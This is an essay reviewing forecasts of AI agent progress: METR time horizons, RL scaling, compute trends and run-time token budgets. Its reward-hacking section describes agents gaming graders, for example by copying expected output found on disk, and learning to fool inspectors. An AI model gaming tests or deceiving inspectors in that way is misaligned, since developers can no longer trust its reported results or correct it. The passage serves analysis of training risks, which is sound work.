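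Cotra, too, wants far more concrete data. She said in November that this is the debate's most urgent need, and that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

### Scores will rise more slowly

Exponential growth rarely lasts. Marcus compares people who extend the METR chart indefinitely to someone who sees a baby double in weight in four months and expects a trillion-pound adult. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that if AI companies' revenue, about $20 billion, kept growing 4.1-fold a year, it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, close to the output of the whole world economy. The group gives this extrapolation some weight but warns that revenue trends change all the time.

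That objection applies to any exponential and gives no date for the slowdown. Ord's argument is more useful because it identifies a cause. He attributes most of the recent gains to run-time compute and thinks RL delivers little for the computation it uses. Developers could increase spending on both very quickly because they started from almost nothing, but they can't repeat that increase once the cost is a large part of their budget.

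Suppose a developer uses 1% of its training compute for RL. Over a year it raises the share to 50% while its total compute grows fourfold, so its RL compute grows 200-fold. The next year, the share can at most double, so if total compute grows fourfold again, RL compute can grow at most eightfold, even if the developer stops pretraining entirely. After that, RL compute can grow only as fast as the total. If scores had been rising because of the 200-fold increase, they should rise much more slowly after the first year.

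On this view, the doubling time returns to roughly the old seven months in 2026 or 2027. Progress would still be fast. A horizon of about 45 hours in November 2026 would grow to roughly 150 hours a year later, compared with 450 hours at the current estimate of 3.6 months. The earlier gains would also remain, since two years of doubling every three and a half months leaves horizons about eleven times as long as two years of doubling every seven.

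The slowdown has not appeared so far. METR's November interval excludes a seven-month doubling time, although a trend fitted to a year or more of models would be slow to show a recent change. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute.

The outside economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano are less sure. According to Naam in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, they find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. They leave open how much AI contributed. If rising inputs caused most of the acceleration, Ord's argument could still prove right, but later than its supporters expected.

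### Scores say little about real work

Naam doesn't dispute that scores are rising, and wrote on 21 November that the exponential charts may be "narrowly correct" about success on a benchmark. But he thinks they are badly wrong about improving AI itself, the work that matters most to the forecasts. Using OpenAI's and Google's records of how their own staff use agents, he calculates that the 80% time horizon for this work, meaning the length of task an agent completes 80% of the time, is minutes rather than the hours implied by the benchmark trend.

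He blames the selection of tasks. A benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which rules out much of what makes a job difficult. Lee gives a similar explanation. At work, one task often depends on others, people change their goals along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

Marcus adds that we can't infer anything about general intelligence from a chart of software tasks. He suspects that much of the recent progress comes from harnesses and from tools such as code interpreters, which work best where a program can check the answer formally. In May 2026 he predicted that Claude Mythos Preview would complete under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, of the jobs in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of online work.

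In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products, which is slower, and reorganising work around those products, which is slower still. They expect the economic effects to take decades. Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tasks in METR's November update, and Newsroom America reports that he was not surprised when models fell short on them.

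The main evidence on the other side comes from inside the companies. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure comes from interviews and informal Slack polls. METR estimates only about a twofold speedup in Anthropic's overall progress. The gap suggests that staff overestimate the help, or that AI mostly saves time on work that was not holding research back.

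The two sides also trust different kinds of evidence. The commentator Hanania, who sees AI as a normal technology, says his side prefers market indicators, while people who expect upheaval listen to those who work in the industry. Both sources can mislead, because markets can be slow to price in something without precedent and people who build AI have reasons to believe in it.

### The learning method itself is limited

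Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge. Many people who train language models cite the essay to support their approach, but Sutton disagrees with them. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models mainly imitate what people have written and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions as they go.

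In the file-conversion task described earlier, an agent may discover halfway through that one record lacks a field, and use that discovery for the rest of the run. But the run doesn't change the model, so the next run starts without the discovery unless the harness has saved a note. A new employee would remember it. Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from the results of its actions, but only during training.

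LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, thinks that predicting text can't give a system an adequate model of the physical world, and that planning requires one. He wants to build systems that learn to predict the effects of their actions.

Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees only in part. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he said that current methods would keep improving and could earn their developers a lot of money. But he said that models generalise far worse than people do, and that AI had returned to an age of research after an age of scaling. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at it but lacks the judgement of a talented student who practised for 100. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a human is 5 to 20 years away.

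High benchmark scores are consistent with this view, since the student with 10,000 hours of practice would also score highly. That also makes the view hard to test. None of the three has named a score that current methods cannot exceed, and each new record barely affects their main claim. The clearest evidence against this view would be agents that get better at a job over months of doing it, without retraining.

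### Where the views conflict

Cotra and Naam could both accept a 200-hour horizon in 2027, but they disagree about how useful agents with that score would be. Naam would expect the agents still to need frequent help with ordinary research. The AI Futures Project would not, because it defines its superhuman researcher by what a company would do with its staff, and no benchmark score alone can establish that.

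Ord and the AI Futures Project directly disagree about future scores, and measurements over the next year or two should favour one of their views. Sutskever's position is compatible with either, because he expects current methods to keep improving for some time before they fall short.

Some people combine parts of several views. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He bases the early dates largely on METR's trend. The later ones allow for a shortage of computing power around 2028, and for the chance that written notes may not make up for a model's inability to keep learning. He gives even odds that AI would then take less than ten more years to do half of those jobs in practice.

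Seven questions divide the four groups. Where a group has not addressed a question directly, the table gives the answer that its argument implies.

| Question | Cotra, AI Futures, Anthropic | Ord | Naam, Marcus, Kapoor, Narayanan | Sutton, LeCun, Sutskever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will more RL keep raising scores quickly? | Yes | No, each gain will cost far more | Yes, where a program can check the answer | For a while, on tasks close to the training |
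| Can pretraining, run-time compute and better harnesses sustain the pace? | Yes, for at least the next year | No, run-time compute becomes too expensive | On benchmarks, perhaps | They help, but the model still doesn't learn on the job |
| Will data and training environments run short? | Not soon | His argument doesn't depend on it | Yes, for work that needs judgement | Needing so much data is itself the fault |
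| Does the bitter lesson favour language-model agents? | Yes, they improve with computation | Only while computation can grow quickly | Their argument doesn't depend on it | Sutton: no, they rely too heavily on human text |
| Will agents become reliable on long tasks? | Yes, as horizons grow | Yes, but more slowly | Much later than the 50% horizon suggests | Probably not without a new method |
| Do gains on benchmarks carry over to real work? | Largely | Partly | Much less than the charts imply | Poorly, because models generalise badly |
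| Will AI-assisted research speed up progress? | Yes, it already does | Not enough to prevent a slowdown | Less than forecast, because real research is messy | Only if it leads to a better way of learning |

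## Reinforcement learning on agentic tasks and its returns

Ord and the AI Futures Project disagree about whether more reinforcement learning will keep raising scores quickly. Most published evidence comes from small models solving maths problems, so it applies only indirectly to agents.

### One training step

Suppose a developer turns the file-conversion task described earlier into an RL environment. The model attempts it eight times from the same starting point. Because the model chooses each word partly at random, the attempts differ. In some, it reads enough example files to infer the rules, and in others it guesses too early. A test program compares each result with the correct files and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training then makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. The developer repeats this process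 on thousands of tasks.

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a common way to set the size of each adjustment. It gives every attempt a number called the advantage. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give the formula, which apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero is:

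advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the eight attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A pass has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and a failure has −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the two passing attempts with a weight of 1.73, and lowers the probability of every token in the six failures with a weight of 0.58. The algorithm also limits how much a single update can gain from changing any one probability.

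| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The rarer a success is within its group, the more strongly training reinforces it. But if all attempts in a group pass or all fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts has about an 8% chance of containing a pass, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. *BroRL* (2025) argues for very large groups. In its simulations, they made updates more stable and stopped correct answers from losing probability.

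Khatri and colleagues left a problem out of an update when all the model's attempts at it earned the same reward, and dropped it permanently once the model had solved it at least 90% of the time. Both changes raised the score at which training levelled off. A developer therefore needs a steady supply of tasks that the current model sometimes solves.

### Why long tasks teach slowly

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, whether or not it mattered. On a short task, comparison within the group largely corrects for this. If the model starts all eight attempts by listing the files, and two of them pass, that command gets an advantage of +1.73 twice and −0.58 six times. These cancel, as they should, because the command made no difference to the result. If the model opens a fourth example file in both passing attempts and in only one of the failures, the advantages add up to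 about +2.9, and the model will do it more often.

Attempts at the same long task soon diverge. By the fiftieth command, each may be in a different situation, so training has little to compare any one command with. A failed attempt may contain 199 sensible commands and one that deleted a file the model needed, and training makes all 200 less likely. Such errors in training average out only over a great many attempts, and long attempts take a lot of compute. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes software-repair training in which each update uses 16 tasks with 64 attempts at each, and one attempt can run to 200 turns and 256,000 tokens. If every attempt reached that limit, a single update would involve about 260 million tokens.

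*Long-MDR* (2026) reports that a standard recipe worked poorly for training research agents over more than 75 rounds of tool use. Early in training, the model used its long attempts badly. Later, its attempts became too similar for it to learn much from them, and progress could stall before it reached its best score. Gradually lengthening the attempts helped, as did intervening when they became less varied.

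Partial credit gives a model more feedback in training than a single pass or fail at the end, but it doesn't make up for a weak starting model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compares models on a trip-planning task. Trained with the same partial-credit reward, a model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded 33% of the time and one with 7 billion succeeded 63%.

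RL teaches agents useful habits. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) compares 100 runs by an agent before RL with 100 afterwards. Generic shell commands fell from 22.6% to 13.9% of its tool calls as it switched to more specialized tools. With another harness, the agent checked its work more and recovered better from failed commands. Recovery was still its weakest skill, and it matters a great deal on METR's tasks.

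### How gains depend on computation

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, carried out the first large public study of RL scaling. It took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). They mainly trained a model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, on about 53,000 maths problems. They held back 1,000 problems, tested the model on these every 100 training steps, and fitted an S-curve to the results:

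R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after computation C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate training would approach with unlimited computation. C_mid is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A recipe with a high B is efficient, but it can still have a low ceiling.

Their best recipe, ScaleRL, had a B of about 2 in one set of experiments. With that B, training achieves 50% of the possible gain at C_mid, 80% at twice that computation, 94% at four times and 98% at eight times. After C_mid, successive doublings add much less each time.

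The curve predicted the results of longer training runs well. Khatri and colleagues chose their recipe using runs of up to 16,000 GPU-hours, then trained one model for 100,000. A curve fitted to the first half of that run closely matched the second half. On a larger model, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. Three repeats of a run suggested a margin of error of 0.02 on the curve's ceiling. However, these forecasts extend a run only two- or threefold, and the argument about future returns concerns increases of ten times to a million times.

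The ceiling also depends on the training recipe and the model. In one comparison, computing the model's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers and larger batches also raised it. The larger model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the smaller one's results with a sixth of the RL computation. A flattening curve therefore shows that a particular recipe is nearing its ceiling on a particular model, and a developer can change either.

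It is hard to predict from early training whether performance will reach a ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both the S-curve above and a straight line against the logarithm of computation, which has no ceiling, to the first 200 steps of two training runs. The two fitted almost equally well. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. Performance stayed closer to the straight line for the model trained only on maths, but levelled off towards a ceiling for the model trained on maths and code. Forecasts were reliable for maths tests but much less so for coding and planning.

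There is even less evidence for agents. Khatri and colleagues left multi-turn training to future work. *ProRL Agent* (2026) reports that a tool-using agent's average reward on science and maths problems rose from about 0.2 to 0.65 over 60 training steps with no sign of levelling off. That run was short, though, as Khatri and colleagues' longest had 7,400 steps. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds smooth, predictable scaling in Craftax, a survival game that takes many steps, but its agents are small networks trained only to play the game, not language models. Cheng and colleagues cite Meta's report that training scores for its Muse Spark model rose in proportion to the logarithm of RL steps. None of these results covers tasks that take a person hours.

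### How much a pass or fail can teach

Ord has a theoretical reason to expect long tasks to teach little for their cost. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay he wrote for an Oxford research group on AI governance, compares the information a model gets from pretraining with what it gets from RL. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, learning whether it passed provides on average this many bits:

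H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The average information from a pass/fail result is highest, at one bit, when the success rate is 50%. At 25%, as in the worked example, it is 0.81 bits. At 1%, it is only 0.08 bits, because failure was almost certain.

Ord estimates that pretraining provides about 3 bits of information per token for most of training. In RL, a model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it receives at most one bit, and on tasks as long as METR's it may write a million. At a million tokens, RL would provide around a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same computation.

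He cautions that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a model may use one kind of information better than another. Partial credit can carry more than one bit, and knowing whether a plan worked may be worth more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. His best guess is that RL works because it teaches narrow skills in depth, and that progress will suffer on subjects the model isn't trained on.

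The argument also explains why RL needs so much computation better than it explains diminishing returns. If RL needed a million times as much computation as pretraining at every stage, the graph of its score against the logarithm of computation would shift to the right but keep the same slope. The slope would become shallower only if that multiple grew during training, for instance because the attempts kept getting longer. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Hilton and colleagues that longer tasks need not make the slope shallower. In their experiments, task length changed the coefficient of the scaling law but not its exponent, so longer tasks needed more computation by a constant factor, and further improvement took the same proportional increase in computation as on short tasks. Their work predates RL on reasoning models, so the finding may not apply there.

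### The price of the next gain

Ord's other argument is empirical and appears in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, from October 2025, which uses OpenAI's graphs to estimate how much computation RL gains require. When OpenAI announced o1, it showed how the model's score on AIME, a maths competition, rose with RL computation and with run-time computation. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord judged that each covered a hundredfold increase. That increase in run-time computation raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL computation raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

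At that rate, Ord reasons, raising the score from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL. A later graph for o3 roughly agrees, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. Ord's 10,000 is a round number; a straight line through the o1 figures gives about 4,300, and one through the o3 figures gives about 7,400.

Ord argues that RL was cheap to expand only while it was a tiny part of the training budget. In his example, the tenfold increase in RL from o1 to o3 raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord thought developers might manage one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 before cheap scaling ended. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* projects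 that RL computation will grow only about fourfold a year after that.

Ord's figures imply a gain of about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in RL computation. Nobody has shown that agents' success rates rise by as much. If they did, a 16-point gain in the middle of the range would roughly triple the 50% time horizon, based on the slope of 0.4 that METR's data give for Claude Opus 4.5. With RL computation growing fourfold a year, RL alone would then double the horizon about once a year. METR currently estimates that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so most of the growth would have to come from pretraining, run-time computation and better methods.

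Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that a few points on graphs without numbers are weak evidence for an exchange rate. Better methods can also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, ScaleRL improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, although at far lower computation than o1 or o3. On a logarithmic scale, doubling the slope means that a gain that needed 10,000 times the computation would need only 100 times. OpenAI had little reason to economise while RL was a small part of its costs, and Epoch AI expects that algorithms and training tasks have improved considerably since. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that RL improves performance largely by letting models use longer outputs, but adds that RL has also let models do tasks, including many of METR's, that earlier models could not do with any amount of run-time computation.

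A year later, the evidence supports Epoch AI's view, since horizons have kept growing quickly. But developers don't publish how much RL they use, so this growth could come from better RL, bigger budgets or other parts of training. Ord's accounting is hard to dispute, but his estimate of how much scores rise with computation is much weaker because it rests on one company's results in one maths competition.

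### Whether RL adds ability or sharpens it

Returns would also run out if RL only made a model more consistent at things it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

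RL can raise a model's average score while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose the base model (the model before RL) solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and after RL it solves one 90% of the time and the other never. Its pass@1, the average success rate on a single attempt, rises from 5% to 45%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only one.

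Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and visual reasoning. RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RL, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did widen the range of problems the model could solve.

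Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind a base model's correct answers to 25 primary-school maths problems that it rarely solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the model's success on these problems. They also suggested that more RL, or training in which the model interacts with an environment over many turns, might overcome the limit. Later researchers have tried both.

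ProRL, published a month later by Liu and colleagues, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues, this longer training uncovered solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in the same models. Given 1,024 attempts per problem, the models usually solved a narrower range of maths problems after RL. On BoxNet, a planning task the base model rarely solved, RL raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%, and pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9%.

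The BoxNet result doesn't prove that RL created a new ability. Suppose the base model uses a working strategy once in 10,000 attempts, which gives it about a 10% chance of solving the problem in 1,024 tries. If RL makes the strategy a hundred times more common, success within 1,024 tries becomes nearly certain, even though the model has learned no new strategy. Cheng and colleagues prove that such shifts can widen or narrow the measured range.

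They also compared the model's solutions to 240 questions before and after RL. The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7. But 12.7% of the answers after RL took an approach that was missing from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that those approaches are new, since an approach that the base model uses in 5% of attempts has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16.

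In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested an agent with a search tool. Their hardest questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each question, the base model solved 77 of 100 of these questions and the RL-trained model solved 81. The researchers conclude that RL expands what agents can do.

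That conclusion is too strong for the data. With RL, the model gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in five. It also gained five and lost one on questions with two independent searches, so the result doesn't show that the gain came from better chaining of searches. The comparison with imitation is more convincing. A model trained to copy expert solutions to the same 200 training problems solved 73 of the sequential questions. Of the ten sequential questions that only one of the two models solved, the RL-trained model solved nine. Copying expert solutions seems to have damaged abilities that the model kept when it learned from its own attempts.

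Combining known skills is a more promising route to new ability. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports RL training on pairs of maths problems joined so that the second depends on the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69% on unseen chains of three problems, compared with 40% after RL on separate problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that RL on an arithmetic puzzle carried over to larger puzzles and to solutions with unfamiliar structures, though some structures stayed difficult.

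RL's gains also have limits. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that RL extended two-part chains to chains of three to five parts, but only if the model had first seen two-part examples. Without them, RL brought no improvement, even though the model had every separate skill. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL raised accuracy on one geometry skill by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%, but gains were much smaller on problems that combined skills. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites experiments by Qin and colleagues in which RL mainly made models better at carrying out solutions they already knew, while poor planning held them back on unfamiliar problems.

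Sharpening may be enough to raise agents' scores for quite a while. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake is fatal, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about one attempt in 38,000, and its pass@1,000 is about 3%. At 99% per step, it finishes 37% of attempts and its pass@1,000 is about 100%, even though RL has taught it no new step. The longer the task, the less the distinction between sharpening and new ability matters for the score. The distinction still matters when a task needs an idea that the base model almost never produces, because then no attempt earns a reward and every advantage is zero.

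### Reward hacking

RL strengthens whatever behavior the grader rewards. Suppose the model inferred the conversion rules in one of the two passing attempts in the worked example, but in the other found the expected output on the disk and copied it. Both attempts have an advantage of +1.73, so training encourages copying the output as strongly as inferring the rules.

Developers often add a penalty to RL training for drifting away from the starting model. Cheng and colleagues' theory predicts that if this penalty is very small, the trained model ends up using only rewarded strategies, in the same relative proportions as the starting model used them. Cheng and colleagues don't discuss cheating, but their result should apply to any strategy that the grader accepts. A model that begins by solving a task honestly 10% of the time and cheating successfully 5% of the time would end up passing every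 time, with a third of its passes fake. If it began with 1% honest success and 5% successful cheating, five in six passes would be fake. With no penalty, the theory predicts that the model settles on whichever rewarded strategy was most common at the start, which in the second example is cheating.

In this simple model, cheating displaces legitimate solutions most on tasks that the agent can barely do without cheating, and developers need those tasks if more RL is to keep improving the agent. The recorded pass rate would still rise, so a scaling curve fitted to the grader's results could show steady gains while the agent was mostly learning to exploit the grader's flaws.

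Graders can also reward bad methods that involve no deliberate trick. Yue and colleagues checked six very hard competition problems that an RL-trained model had answered correctly, and on only four did they find at least one correct answer backed by valid reasoning. The base model did about as well, so RL had not caused the problem, but a grader that checks only the final answer cannot correct it. *OMEGA* describes a matrix problem on which the base model handled unfamiliar cases unusually well. RL then undid this, apparently by reinforcing a brittle shortcut.

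Cheating is still a problem, even with leading models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can hide the tests, have people or other models inspect successful runs, and remove tasks that are easy to cheat on. These measures cost money that could have gone to more training, and a model can learn to fool inspectors just as it learned to exploit tests. The return on further RL therefore depends on the quality of the graders as well as the amount of computation.

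### The missing experiment

One published experiment could settle most of this. A developer would take a recent base model and a fixed set of training tasks that take people between an hour and a week. It would train separate copies of the model with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of RL computation, using the best current recipe at each level. It would then test every copy on unseen tasks with the same run-time budget, and have people check the successful runs for cheating.

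If Ord's exchange rate holds for agents, each tenfold increase in RL training should add about 16 points in the middle of the range. Gains of 30 points or more that continued through the last increase would show that his rate described OpenAI's early methods and not RL in general. Gains that shrank towards zero would mean that current training methods were close to their limit. Giving the base model and the most heavily trained copy a few thousand attempts at each task would show whether RL had enabled the model to solve any task that the base model never solved.

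## What pretraining, run-time compute and harnesses add

At Ord's exchange rate, RL alone would double agents' time horizon about once a year, while METR puts the actual doubling time at 3.6 months. Even if his rate is too pessimistic, other improvements are contributing. Developers can pretrain a bigger model, let the finished model compute for longer on each task, or give it a better harness. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over every later use, but pays for run-time compute on every task. A harness costs little once somebody has written it.

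### Growth in training compute

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). Most of the growth comes from spending. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. Multiplying the two rates gives compute growth of 5.2-fold a year.

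Developers have also trained models for longer, which Epoch AI credits with about a third of the growth in training scale since 2018. It estimates that training runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that runs for leading models will reach that length around 2027. After that, developers would have to add chips faster or accept slower growth in scale.

Developers also get more out of each unit of compute. Researchers measure this gain by how fast the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls. In February 2026 Epoch AI published a best guess that it falls tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. Combined with fivefold annual growth in compute, that is like having 50 times as much compute each year, or anywhere from 10 to 250 times.

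The range is wide because developers rarely publish their training compute and benchmarks saturate too quickly to follow for long. Central estimates in the studies that Epoch AI reviewed start at threefold a year. At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its figure by weighting different levels of ability by judgement.

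A tenfold yearly gain is also hard to explain by new inventions. At that rate, the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have brought about a millionfold gain, yet their designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI suggests that better training data accounts for much of the gain. Another part may come from a few older inventions that help more at larger scale. In one set of experiments, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds at full scale, efficiency gains partly depend on growth in spending and would slow if spending grew more slowly.

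### Why GPT-5 needed less training compute than GPT-4.5

The fivefold trend describes the largest training runs, which have often not produced the best models. Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI's o3 was one of them, so more training compute can't explain much of the rise in the 50% horizon from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about an hour and a half for o3.

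OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5. It does better than GPT-4.5 on tasks such as coding and search, even though Epoch AI thinks it very likely took less compute to train. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it. The RL methods behind reasoning models then made the later stage far more productive, and Epoch AI estimates that they let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. For example, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training with the new methods would give the same result as spending $200 million and $2 million with the old ones. OpenAI could therefore get better results from a smaller model by putting more RL into it.

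Applying the same RL to GPT-4.5 might have produced an even better model. But each experiment on a large model is slow and expensive, OpenAI probably lacked enough good training tasks, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding.

The comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5. The saving in training compute is also hard to repeat. One estimate found that compute for training after pretraining was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

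The Epoch Capabilities Index can be used to estimate roughly how much models improve without reasoning training. The best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so 6 points a year would double it every ten months. This probably underestimates what pretraining adds now, because a better pretrained model also gains more from RL.

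### What a larger token budget buys

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how run-time compute affects agents. Its *More compute, more capability* (2026) varied the token budget, the number of tokens an agent may use on a task before the evaluators stop it. The tests included a suite of narrow hacking exercises and public benchmarks in software, mathematics and healthcare.

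Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved results by about 25% on two software benchmarks, TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. About 8% of the hacking exercises needed at least 10 million tokens, and some needed 50 million. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score stopped rising within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an attack.

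AISI also estimated horizons at two token budgets. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% horizon of about 2 hours on the hacking exercises. With 50 million tokens, 20 times as many, the horizon was about 14 hours, or about seven times as long.

The newest models gained most from the larger token budget. Across models released over about a year, the horizon grew around 60% faster at that budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million tokens and 40 to 50 days at 50 million. It lists GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8 among the models tested.

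A doubling every 79 days, the middle of the first range, is 4.6 doublings a year. Growth that is 60% faster adds another 2.8 doublings a year, or a factor of seven. That equals the best models' entire gain from the larger budget, so the trend lines imply that the leading models of a year earlier gained almost nothing from it because they couldn't make good use of 50 million tokens.

The 14-hour figure is uncertain. In an earlier analysis, AISI warned that its estimates of longer horizons depended on only six tasks of eight hours or more. Progress was also uneven, and newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks.

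Longer tasks need more tokens, but it is unclear how many more. For each of 289 tasks, 211 of them METR's, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens. It reports that tokens rise roughly in proportion to human time, or somewhat more slowly. But it also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures rise much faster than human time. If a one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens, strict proportion gives 300,000 for an hour and 12 million for a 40-hour week. If the round figures are closer to the truth, agents need more tokens per hour of human work on long tasks than on short ones.

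### Ten tries at a task

A developer can also use run-time compute to make several attempts at a task. Suppose an agent solves a task 20% of the time, and a perfect checker recognises a correct solution. Ten independent attempts all fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the agent succeeds at least once 89% of the time. With five attempts the chance of success is 67%, and with twenty it is 99%.

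This arithmetic soon gives absurd results for a whole benchmark. An agent with a 6.7% chance of success on each try would succeed at least once in ten tries half the time. On the success curve for Claude Opus 4.5, tasks with a 6.7% success rate are almost a hundred times as long as those at its 50% horizon. The arithmetic therefore implies that running the model ten times would make its horizon almost a hundred times longer, which doesn't happen in practice.

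Tries at the same task aren't independent if the agent's chance of success varies between tasks. If an agent that scores 20% on a benchmark has a 20% chance on every task, ten tries raise its score to about 89%. If it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the others, its score stays at 20% however many tries it gets. Between these extremes, if it has no chance on half the tasks and a 40% chance on each of the rest, ten tries raise its score to just under 50%.

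Real agents are somewhere in between, since a model that misunderstands a task once tends to misunderstand it again. On METR's tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 passed about a third of the tasks every time it tried them and failed about a third every time. With a perfect checker to pick out successful attempts, repeated tries could raise its score from about half to about two thirds.

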